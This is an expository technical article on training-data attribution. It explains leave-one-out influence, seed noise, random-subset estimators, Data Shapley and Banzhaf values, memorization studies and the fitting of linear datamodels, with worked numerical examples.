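# Datamodels, Simfluence and the Cost of Tracing Model Behaviour to Training Data by Retraining

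## What does it mean for a training example to influence a model?

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training data contributed to a model's behaviour. A developer who finds that a language model repeats a false claim, or that an image classifier mistakes a boat for an aeroplane, may want to know which training examples are responsible. One way to find out is to train many models on different data, record how they behave, and fit a simple predictor to the records. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) fits functions that predict a model's output on one input from the list of examples in its training set. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) instead predicts how a model's error on one input rises and falls as it trains on examples in a given order.

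A training run usually begins with a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are random. At each step the training program feeds the network a small batch of examples, computes the loss, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The loss measures how far an output is from the right answer, so a language model's loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that came next. Large language models first learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, in a long stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is a shorter run that starts from the pretrained weights and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples.

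Two training runs on the same data rarely produce the same model. The random starting weights differ, the examples arrive in a different order, and the hardware can round its arithmetic differently. This variation is called seed noise, after the "seed" that starts a program's random-number generator.

### Influence as a comparison of two worlds

Influence is a counterfactual quantity: train with the example, train without it, and compare. Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ examples and $z_i$ one of them. Let $x$ be the target example, the input whose output somebody wants to explain, and let $f(x;S)$ be the output on $x$ of a model trained on $S$. The output may be the loss on $x$, or a classifier's margin in favour of the correct label. Seed noise makes $f(x;S)$ a random variable, so the definition needs an average over runs:

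$$\text{influence}(z_i, x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x; S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x; S \setminus \{z_i\})\big]$$

This is the leave-one-out score. When $f$ is the loss, a negative score means that the example helped. (Some authors subtract the other way round, which flips the sign and nothing else.)

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that any statement of influence depends on three choices: the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the training data, and the training process that turns the changed data into another model. They tested how much these choices matter using logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. That model has a single best solution, so they could compute the counterfactuals accurately and compare them without noise from random seeds. Ranking the training examples by the effect of removing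 them still gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of raising their weight, though neither ranking was mistaken. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, draw the practical conclusion that an estimate of the effect of removing a document does not justify a decision to reweight it or to replace the mixture of data it came from.

### Redundant examples

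Suppose that a training set contains the same sentence twice, and that one copy is enough to teach a model the fact in it. With both copies the loss on a question about the fact is, say, 0.2. With one copy it is still 0.2, and with neither it is 2.0. Leave-one-out gives each copy 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, although deleting the pair would raise the loss by 1.8. (In a real run the second copy also acts as a second dose of training, so the scores would be small rather than exactly zero.)

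*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the general case for an idealised learner that masters a whole group of examples once its training set includes one of them. If every group has at least two members, removing any single example leaves every group covered, so the error stays at zero and every leave-one-out score is zero. Picking the "most valuable" examples by score then amounts to breaking a tie at random. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates this with a toy dataset of clustered points, in which only the point alone in its cluster has a non-zero score.

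These cases are constructed, but redundancy is common in real data. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) notes that many widely used datasets contain duplicates, and considers what would happen if royalties were based on leave-one-out scores. Two copyright owners with nearly identical material would each score close to zero, so neither would receive a share, even if the model depended heavily on the material they had in common.

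There is some evidence that leave-one-out scores also perform poorly in practice. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, searched three datasets for mislabelled examples by inspecting the training data in order of value, starting with the lowest. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for a logistic regression model, but for the other two models it did about as well as inspecting examples at random. The experiment does not show whether the failures were due to redundancy or to other causes, such as noise. However, their proposed remedy, averaging an example's effect over many subsets of the data, does address redundancy directly.

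The opposite interaction occurs when a model can learn something only from two documents together. Removing either one then destroys the ability, so each document gets credit for all of it. In the numbers above, each would score −1.8 and the scores would sum to −3.6, twice the effect of removing both. Guu and colleagues describe both kinds of interaction and fault earlier attribution methods for ignoring them by adding up single scores.

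The leave-one-out score is still correct, since deleting one copy of a duplicated sentence changes nothing. But people usually want to know where the model got the fact, which is a different question. Guu and colleagues cite a similar argument from Søgaard and colleagues (2021), that removing one example tends to change very little because other examples contain similar information, so attribution methods should not all try to predict leave-one-out scores.

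### Effects smaller than the noise

The expectations in the formula are averages over all possible runs, but a single pair of runs gives only one sample for each. If the example's true effect is small compared with the seed noise, we can learn almost nothing about it from the difference between the two models.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the output between seeds and $\delta$ the example's true influence. Training $k$ models with the example and $k$ without it estimates the difference with a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. For $\delta$ to be at least two standard errors from zero, $k$ must be at least $8\sigma^2/\delta^2$. If $\delta$ is one tenth of $\sigma$, that means 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images, so scoring them all this way would take about 40 million runs.

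*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) measured the noise by retraining models with and without each training example. To make this feasible for every example, the experiments used tiny datasets: 150 images of handwritten digits and 500 photographs from CIFAR-10. For each example, the researchers collected fifty versions of a small network trained with it and fifty trained without it, taking the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs. They then tested, for every pair of training and test images, whether the change in loss differed from zero. When the runs started from different random weights, the p-values averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05. When the runs shared their starting weights and differed only in how the examples were batched, the averages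 fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Most of the noise thus came from initialisation. Larger architectures were noisier. With only the batches varying, the p-values for a vision transformer averaged 0.786 on the digits.

These averages are better for comparing settings than as probabilities. If no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values averaging 0.5, so a mean of 0.692 suggests that the test is somewhat miscalibrated. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a minority of pairs showed a clear and stable influence in most of the experiments, and they advise using attribution only for such pairs. This is sensible advice, but identifying those pairs takes many training runs.

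### The average model and the particular model

Averaging over seeds makes influence a property of the training procedure, describing what models trained this way on this data tend to do. Ilyas and colleagues say that their method studies the whole distribution of models an algorithm produces, not any specific member of it. But someone with one deployed model may well want to know what an example did to that model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) argues that data valuations based on retraining cannot assess an example's contribution to a specific trained model, and that their scores are unstable when training is random.

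Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, put the difference into an equation. Let $\hat f$ be an attribution method's prediction for a given training set and $f$ the output of one actual run on that set. The expected squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

A better method can shrink the first term. The second is pure seed noise, which no method that uses only the data can reduce. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate it by fixing the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that the output depends only on the training data. Influence is then the difference the example made to this particular run, everything else being equal. They add that averaging good answers for single models over many seeds yields good answers for the average model. The converse fails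 because an average does not determine the individual cases.

"Everything else being equal" needs a definition here. Nguyen and colleagues observe that even if the original model is held fixed, there is no unique model that would have resulted without $z_i$, because the data alone do not determine the outcome of the second run. Fixing the seed picks one candidate, the model produced by the same run with the example's weight set to zero wherever it would have appeared. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on accidents of the run. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits under two orderings that differed only in the positions of two images of the same class. The influence scores of one image were high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared later. These scores were estimates rather than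 retraining results, so some of the gap may be estimation error. Any real difference is useful information for somebody studying that one model, but noise for somebody deciding which data to keep.

Averaging an example's influence over training runs can hide differences that matter. Panda and colleagues imagine two suspect examples with the same mean influence. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while deleting the second raises it by 1%, but only in one run out of ten. A developer who will retrain once should delete the first, and one who will retrain many times and keep the best model should delete the second. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found a related case in a small synthetic regression problem, where removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but sharply increased the spread of predictions between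 runs. They propose comparing whole distributions of outputs, and the difference in means is one of several ways to do this. For most purposes the mean is still the natural starting point, and it is what the leave-one-out formula defines.

### Causing an answer and supporting it

A third question, often given the same name, is whether a document supports a model's answer. If a language model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres, a search may turn up an astronomy page with the same figure. The page supports the answer, but it may have played no part in producing it and may not even have been in the training data. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the search for supporting documents corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution. The paper argues for systems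 that offer both, since a lawyer using a generated document needs to know that it agrees with the law and also what it borrowed from.

Counterfactual influence is only the contributive kind, so an influential example need not contain the information in the output, and an example that contains it need not be influential. Worledge and colleagues note that attribution methods sometimes flag training documents whose content is irrelevant to the output. Matlin and colleagues, reviewing work on tracing facts to pretraining data, report that influential examples can support an answer without stating the fact, by teaching the model what sort of answer usually goes with a relation or a name. A reader who expects the most influential document to state the fact may therefore dismiss a correct result.

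### Retraining, gradients and simulation

Methods for estimating influence fall roughly into two groups, according to how they obtain the counterfactual. Retraining-based methods, of which leave-one-out is the simplest, learn from the results of many actual training runs. Gradient-based methods, such as influence functions and TracIn, need few or no extra runs. They use derivatives of the loss to work out which way a training example pushes the weights and whether that push lowers the loss on the target example. This takes far less compute, but it usually estimates the effect of slightly changing an example's weight in the training loss, or of taking one more training step on it, rather than the effect of retraining without it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Bae and colleagues that influence functions, as practitioners compute them, can track a quantity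 other than the leave-one-out effect. The two kinds of method can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

Datamodels and Simfluence are both retraining-based methods. Only Simfluence simulates a training run, although both are sometimes called "simulation-based". A datamodel takes a list of which examples were in the training set and predicts the final model's output, without modelling the steps in between. Simfluence takes a curriculum, which is the ordered sequence of training batches, and predicts the loss on the target example after each step.

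## How can influence be measured by training on random subsets?

In leave-one-out retraining, each model gives evidence about only the image left out of its training data, so a dataset of 50,000 images needs 50,000 separate batches of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training every model on a random subset of the data. Each model then lacks thousands of images and gives evidence about every image in the dataset, whether or not that image was in its subset.

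### The difference-of-means estimator

Suppose a researcher trains $m$ models, giving each one a random subset $S_j$ that holds a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ training examples. To estimate the influence of $z_i$ on the target example $x$, the researcher sorts the models into those that saw $z_i$ and those that did not, and subtracts one average output from the other:

$$\widehat{\text{influence}}(z_i, x) = \underset{j:\, z_i \in S_j}{\text{mean}}\; f(x; S_j) \;-\; \underset{j:\, z_i \notin S_j}{\text{mean}}\; f(x; S_j)$$

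For the next training example, the researcher sorts the same models into two new groups, without training any more. Adding a new target example also takes little compute, because running a trained model on one more input takes far less than training it.

Since the subsets are random, both groups of models were trained on the same mixture of other examples on average, and differ only in whether they included $z_i$. The method works like a randomised medical trial that tests 50,000 treatments at once. Ilyas and colleagues note that the quantity being estimated is known in causal inference as the average treatment effect. They prove that when each subset contains half the training data, the estimate converges to a rescaled linear datamodel as the number of models grows.

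### How many models does it take?

Assume that half of the models saw $z_i$, and that seed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is the only other reason for their outputs to differ. Each average rests on $m/2$ models, so its variance is $2\sigma^2/m$. The variances of the two averages add up, which gives the difference a variance of $4\sigma^2/m$ and a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. An effect $\delta$ lies two standard errors from zero when $\delta = 4\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, or

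$$m = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If $\delta$ is one tenth of $\sigma$, 1,600 models are enough for the whole dataset, whereas leave-one-out needed about 40 million runs on CIFAR-10. But the number of models still grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so an effect of $0.01\sigma$ needs 160,000 models.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the models' subsets also differ in examples other than $z_i$. This variation adds noise, so the correct $\sigma$ for the formula is larger than seed noise alone. Two standard errors is also a weak threshold for testing a whole dataset. If none of the 50,000 images affected the target example, about 2,300 of their estimated effects would still be more than two standard errors from zero by chance.

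The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) prove a stricter version for subsets that include each example independently with probability 1/2. The number of models need only grow with the logarithm of $n$ to get all $n$ scores within a fixed error at once, with high probability. Their guarantee for training fresh pairs of models for each example requires $n$ times as many. In practice, a larger dataset is still likely to need more models, since an example typically has less effect when there are more others like it.

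### What the size of the subsets changes

With subsets of any other size, the two groups are unequal and the standard error becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{m\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. The error is smallest at $\alpha = 1/2$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, very few models are trained without a given example. When each subset omits only one example, the method becomes leave-one-out and requires just as much compute.

Half-size subsets therefore require the fewest models, but they measure what an example adds to a random half of the data, whereas leave-one-out measures what it adds to all the rest. In the earlier example of the duplicated sentence, one copy is enough and deleting both raises the loss by 1.8. A subset that lacks the first copy still contains the second with probability $\alpha$, so each copy scores $-1.8(1-\alpha)$. Two documents that teach a model something only in combination each score $-1.8\alpha$.

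| Share of the data in each subset (α) | Models needed for a fixed effect size, relative to α = 0.5 | Score of each duplicate | Score of each document in a pair that works only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | −0.54 | −1.26 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | −0.18 | −1.62 |
| 0.99 | 25 | −0.02 | −1.78 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the two scores in either pair add up to −1.8, which is the true effect of deleting both. The scores add up this way only for pairs. With ten copies of a sentence, one copy changes the result only if the subset omits the other nine, which happens in about one in 512 half-size subsets. Each copy therefore scores about −0.004.

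Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with photographs. If the target is an ordinary picture of a plane against a blue sky, large subsets nearly always contain enough similar pictures, so the output hardly varies and no influence is attributed to any single image. Smaller subsets sometimes omit most of these similar pictures, and the resulting effect is divided among them. For an unusual picture whose correct classification depends on two or three training images, large subsets work better, because small ones leave out too many other images at once.

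Feldman and Zhang chose subsets containing 70% of the data as a compromise. This requires training about a fifth more models than using 50%. The scores also come from somewhat weaker models than the one trained on all the data. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, their networks reached 72.3% accuracy with 70% of the data and 75.9% with all of it.

### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou avoid choosing a subset size by averaging over all of them. Let $V(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on $S$, for example its accuracy on a test set. Data Shapley, their measure of an example's value, is

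$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\; \underset{|S|=k,\; z_i \notin S}{\text{mean}}\;\big[V(S \cup \{z_i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the marginal contribution of $z_i$ to the subset $S$. The formula averages this contribution over all subsets of each size, then over sizes, so that each size counts equally. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation between players.

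Suppose we add training examples one at a time in a random order, retrain after each addition, and credit each example with the resulting change in performance. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. When ten copies of a sentence are interchangeable, whichever comes first gets the credit, so each copy averages a tenth of the total, which is more sensible than the −0.004 above.

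Exact computation would need a model for every possible subset, of which there are $2^n$. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders. They also save work within each order by stopping once performance comes close to that of the full dataset, and counting the contributions of all later examples as zero. One order can still take up to $n$ runs and yields only one marginal contribution per example. Their experiments accordingly used simple models, small networks, or large pretrained networks in which only the last layer was free to change. (Later methods estimate Shapley values from within a single training run.)

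### What the fairness axioms justify

Ghorbani and Zou call the measure equitable because it meets three conditions. An example should have zero value if adding it to a subset never changes performance. Two examples should have equal value if adding one to a subset always has the same effect on performance as adding the other. If the performance measure is a sum of parts, such as scores on separate test questions, an example's value should be the sum of its values for those parts. They claim that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant factor, satisfies all three conditions, and that leave-one-out does not.

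Leave-one-out gives zero to an example that never matters and equal scores to interchangeable examples, and its scores add up across test questions. These three conditions are therefore not enough to single out the Shapley value. That also requires efficiency, which Wang and Jia include in their list of the Shapley axioms and which means that the values sum to the performance of the model trained on the full dataset. Without efficiency, a family of measures meets the conditions, including leave-one-out, and they differ only in how much weight they give to subsets of each size.

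The case for Data Shapley in particular rests on efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the whole. This matters when dividing a fixed sum between contributors, but finding mislabelled examples requires only a ranking, as Wang and Jia observe, and multiplying every score by ten would not change the ranking. The scores also measure contributions to accuracy, not amounts of money owed. Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly by their scores, because the framework leaves out considerations such as privacy, and because the same data can be worth more or less under another learning algorithm, performance measure or set of companion data. The definition also treats the dataset as fixed and, as *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) points out, ignores the element of chance in collecting it.

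The axioms also don't guarantee that the examples with the highest values make the best training set. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. Three clients offer data, and the test set draws equally on three sources, A, B and C. In the first case, each client holds data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both hold data from A and B, and client 3 holds data from C. All three clients have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. But a buyer who can afford only two clients and chooses 1 and 3 gets an accuracy of 2/3 in the first case and a perfect score in the second.

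Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pair of datasets. In the worst case, no rule based only on Shapley values, or only on leave-one-out scores, can pick the better of two datasets more reliably than guessing. The result covers all conceivable performance functions, and real ones may be easier to handle. For instance, if replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers performance, choosing by Shapley value picks out the clean examples. That would explain why Ghorbani and Zou succeeded with mislabelled data. But the underlying difficulty applies to every method in this section, because a list of $n$ scores cannot record how $n$ examples interact.

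Noise is a more practical problem. The Shapley formula gives each subset size the same total weight, so the few subsets that contain nearly all the examples or almost none each count heavily, and so does the seed noise in their training runs. Wang and Jia computed values for 20 CIFAR-10 images five times with different random seeds and compared the rankings, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset the same weight.

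The difference of means at $\alpha = 1/2$ in effect estimates the Banzhaf value, because almost all subsets of a large dataset contain about half of it. Feldman and Zhang relate their half-size score to the Shapley value, but the average over uniformly random subsets that they describe is the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia also prove that, within this family of measures, only the Banzhaf value can be estimated by a simple difference of means that uses every model for every score. A stable ranking need not be the most useful one. In Wang and Jia's tests of finding deliberately mislabelled examples in 13 datasets, the Banzhaf value did best on six, the Shapley value on three, and other weightings on four.

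### Memorized images

Feldman and Zhang built their estimator to test an explanation of why neural networks memorize. Networks often fit even the mislabelled and bizarre images in their training data. Feldman had argued in earlier theoretical work that this apparent fault is worth accepting when rare kinds of example make up a large part of the data. If the training set has only one photograph of an unusual kind of bobsled, a network must memorize that photograph to recognise similar bobsleds later, and there is no way to tell in advance which unusual examples will turn out to be useful.

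Memorization here means an example's influence on itself, which is the probability that a network gives a training image its assigned label when it trained on that image, minus the probability when it did not. A score near 0 means that the rest of the data was enough to predict the label, or that the network failed to learn it. A score near 1 means that the network gets the label right only if it trained on that image.

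The study used 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. High-scoring images were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images therefore helped the network more than average, even though some were mislabelled.

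The theory also predicts that individual memorized images help the model classify individual test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 35 in MNIST. Most of the test images appeared in only one pair. Other researchers had earlier tried and failed to find such pairs in MNIST by direct leave-one-out.

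An output that is either right or wrong has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with 2,000 models and 70% subsets, the standard error of each influence estimate is at most about 0.024. The threshold of 0.15 for selecting these pairs is about six times that. When Feldman and Zhang repeated the selection on CIFAR-100 with two independent sets of 2,000 models, they got 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list also appeared in the other. They then retrained without the training images from the pairs. Accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy.

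Some of the pairs are less interesting than the theory suggests. Nearly all influences above 0.4 came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, which are an accident of how the datasets were collected. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs mostly showed similar-looking things in unrelated photographs. The pairs also cover only a small part of what the networks learned, since about 9% of CIFAR-100 test images and fewer than 3% of ImageNet test images had a partner. For the other test images, any effect of a single training image was below the threshold.

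At the speeds Feldman and Zhang report, the 4,000 runs on CIFAR-100 would take about 16,000 hours on one graphics processor, and the ImageNet runs roughly 800,000 hours. They tried a shortcut on CIFAR-100, training one full network on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with memorization scores above 0.25, while full retraining found 18,099. The earlier layers had already been trained on every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer removed very little of its influence.

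### Memorized text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the same estimator to three text collections, C4, drawn from a broad web crawl; RealNews, made up of news articles; and the English part of Wiki40B, drawn from Wikipedia. They took the first $2^{21}$ documents (about 2.1 million) from each and trained 400 language models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. Training on quarters requires a third more models than training on halves for the same standard error, but each run processes half as much text, so the total computation is lower.

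A document's memorization score was again its influence on itself. The output was the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicted correctly when given the true text up to that point. Unconventional text scored highest, such as passages in capital letters, tables, bulleted lists and documents that mixed languages. One notice in all capitals scored 0.65, and a recipe for pork and noodle soup scored 0.58. The next highest scorers were mostly news reports of specific events. Template-generated pages scored close to zero, as did many of the hardest texts, which the models failed to learn even after training on them.

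Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews documents that had near-duplicates in the collection, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorization scores (the correlation was −0.39). Repetition lowers the score even when models have learned the text, because a model trained without one copy has usually seen another. Zhang and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since it separates rare information from common phrases and public knowledge. But it makes the score a poor guide to what a model can recite. Studies that search a model's output for copied passages find that it is more likely to reproduce text that occurs often in its training data.

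Memorization is the easiest kind of influence to measure, because a document usually affects predictions of its own text more than predictions of other text. Rankings of documents by memorization agreed closely between separate groups of only 96 models. Influence on other documents was much weaker. In RealNews, the strongest cases were training articles that also appeared, almost word for word, in the validation set (the documents held out for testing). Different reports of the same event had influences of 0.07 or less, and below 0.02 the researchers could see no relationship between the documents in a pair. Every training document had close to zero influence on a typical validation document.

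Each model also trained on its quarter of the documents 60 times, whereas developers usually make far fewer passes over very large collections. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 so that the models would fit a small dataset closely enough to reveal memorization. Accuracy on the validation documents began to decline after about five passes, and by the end the RealNews models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training text but only 31.1% in new text. Memorization grew steadily with the number of passes, so the scores probably exaggerate a document's effect on a model trained on it only once or twice.

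## How is a datamodel built, and why does a linear one work?

A difference of means gives every training example a score, but it does not predict the result of training on a particular half of the data. To make that prediction, Ilyas and colleagues fit a simple function, the datamodel, to the results of many training runs and use it in place of further training.

### Fitting the datamodel

As with the difference of means, the researchers train a network on each random subset $S_j$ and record its output $f(x;S_j)$ on the target example. They also record the subset's inclusion vector, a list of $n$ ones and zeros whose $i$-th entry is 1 if the subset contained $z_i$. After $m$ runs they have $m$ pairs of inclusion vectors and outputs, which they can treat as an ordinary regression dataset.

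The datamodel has a constant $\theta_0$ and one weight $\theta_i$ for each training example:

$$g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i:\, z_i \in S} \theta_i$$

Its prediction is the constant plus the weights of the examples in the subset. The researchers choose the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(g(S_j) - f(x;S_j)\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\theta_i|$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This method, called the LASSO, sets many weights to exactly zero, which fits the expectation that most training images do not affect a given target. For each target, the researchers try 100 values of $\lambda$, keep the one that predicts best on 50,000 networks left out of the fit, then refit using all $m$ networks. They test the result on further subsets not used in the fitting.

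For CIFAR-10, a linear function already has 50,001 unknowns, and a weight for every pair of images would add 1.25 billion more. That is a reason to use a linear function, even though it looks too crude for something as complicated as training a neural network.

Ilyas and colleagues record the correct-class margin as the network's output. A classifier gives each possible label a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The margin is the logit of the correct label minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, so it is positive when the network is right and has no upper or lower limit. Recording only whether the network was right would discard its degree of confidence. It would also be useless for the more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images that the networks always or never classified correctly.

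Another reason for using the margin is that least-squares regression works best when the noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 networks on a single subset and tested whether each image's outputs were normally distributed. Margins passed the test, but correctness, the probability of the correct label and the loss failed it for almost every image. The researchers call the test a heuristic, since regression can work without normal noise and can fail with it.

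If the target is a training image, the researchers leave out every run whose subset contained it. They give no reason, but it is probably memorization. A network trained on the target has seen its correct label, so its margin may be high whatever else was in the subset. With those runs left out, the datamodel measures only how the other images affect the target. At $\alpha = 0.5$, leaving them out also halves the number of usable runs.

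The same pool of networks can be used for every target, as with the difference of means. Ilyas and colleagues ran each network on all 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, then fitted 60,000 datamodels, one per image, from the same training runs.

### A worked regression

Suppose there are four training examples and each subset contains two of them. The six possible subsets give these outputs:

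| Subset | {1,2} | {1,3} | {1,4} | {2,3} | {2,4} | {3,4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A datamodel with weights 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a constant of zero fits all six exactly. For example, the prediction for {1,3} is 3 + 1 = 4.

The differences of means are not the same as these weights:

| Example | Weight | Mean output with it | Mean output without it | Difference |
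|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.33 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Example 1 has a weight of 3 but a difference of only 2. Every subset has two members, so including example 1 leaves out one of the others, and their average weight is 1. Example 4 has a weight of 0, so it has no effect on the output, yet its difference is −2 because it replaces one of the other examples, whose average weight is 2. In general, when subsets have a fixed size, the difference of means for an example is its weight minus the average weight of all the others.

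The weights are not unique, because adding 1 to each and subtracting 2 from the constant leaves every prediction unchanged. So we cannot tell from the runs whether example 4 is useless or harmful, only that its weight is 3 lower than example 1's. If we shift the weights to average zero, they become 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which are exactly three quarters of the differences. With real data, the LASSO penalty selects the shift that leaves most weights at zero.

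Ilyas and colleagues state the general relation as their Lemma 1. Let $w_{\text{OLS}}$ be the weights from least squares without a penalty, with inclusion coded as +1 and exclusion as −1, and let $w_{\text{infl}}$ be the differences of means. If the subsets contain half the data, then as the number of models grows,

$$\Big\|\big(1 + \tfrac{2}{n}\big)\,w_{\text{OLS}} - \tfrac12\, w_{\text{infl}}\Big\| \to 0$$

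The factor of one half appears because going from −1 to +1 is a change of two units. The factor $1 + 2/n$ is approximate. With four examples it equals 1.5, while the true ratio, $n/(n-1)$, is 4/3. With 50,000 images both are so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter.

Lemma 1 describes the limit of infinitely many models, but with a realistic number the choice of method matters a great deal. Ilyas and colleagues compared several methods using 100,000 CIFAR-10 networks, measuring the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs on new subsets. Differences of means based on correctness scored 0.053. Using margins instead of correctness raised this to 0.213, and replacing the differences of means with LASSO raised it to 0.320. Margins also gave better predictions of correctness. Given one run that classified the target correctly and one that did not, margin-based scores ranked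 the correct run higher 65% of the time, compared with 56% for correctness-based scores.

### How the subset size changes the weights

The size of the subsets affects which training examples receive weight. As with the ten copies of a sentence, a duplicate changes the output only when the subset omits all the other copies. If any one of $k$ duplicate images is enough to raise the output by 1, and each enters a subset independently with probability $\alpha$, each copy therefore gets a weight of

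$$(1-\alpha)^{k-1}$$

For ten duplicates, each copy's weight is 0.39 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.002 at $\alpha = 0.5$. A datamodel fitted to half-size subsets would therefore give the group almost no weight. With the smaller subsets, the ten weights add up to 3.9, although deleting all ten copies from the full dataset lowers the output by only 1. The weights add up to 1 at $\alpha \approx 0.23$ for ten duplicates and at about 0.05 for a hundred, so no single value of $\alpha$ suits groups of every size.

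Ilyas and colleagues checked this pattern in a simulation where they could measure the true effects. Their dataset had 125 points described by 150 yes-or-no features, some present in a tenth of the points and others in up to half. They fitted datamodels to a linear regression trained on random subsets, then compared the predicted and actual effects of deleting every point with a given feature. The best subset size for prediction was small for common features and large for rare ones. The pattern was less regular with real photographs. The datamodel with $\alpha = 0.1$ identified a set of near-duplicates of one CIFAR-10 target that the datamodel with $\alpha = 0.5$ missed, but larger subsets did better for other targets.

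Small subsets also produce weaker networks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.0% with all the data, 89.6% with half and 71.6% with a tenth. A datamodel for $\alpha = 0.1$ therefore describes how data affects networks that make more than four times as many errors as the full-data network someone would deploy.

### How accurate are the predictions?

For the main test, Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels to 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks at $\alpha = 0.5$. They then drew new half-size subsets, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged their margins to remove most of the seed noise. The correlation between these averages and the datamodels' predictions was above 0.99.

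This figure is less impressive than it sounds because it pools many target images. Some images are easy and have high margins after almost any training run, while others are hard. A predictor that used only each image's usual margin and ignored the subset would therefore also have a high correlation across images. Plots for three randomly chosen images show a linear relationship within each image, which is better evidence that the datamodels had learned the effect of the subset.

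The correlation of 0.320 reported above is an average of correlations for individual images. It is so much lower partly because it compares predictions with single runs, which contain all the seed noise. Suppose the choice of subset accounts for 10% of the variance in an image's margin and seed noise for the other 90%. Even a perfect prediction of the average margin would then have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ with single runs. Averaging 100 runs for each subset would raise the correlation to 0.96. A low correlation with single runs is therefore compatible with an excellent datamodel, though it does not prove that we have one.

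The penalty matters because, without it, the regression fits this same noise in the runs it was given. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks without a penalty predicted new outcomes less accurately than those fitted to 10,000 with the best penalty.

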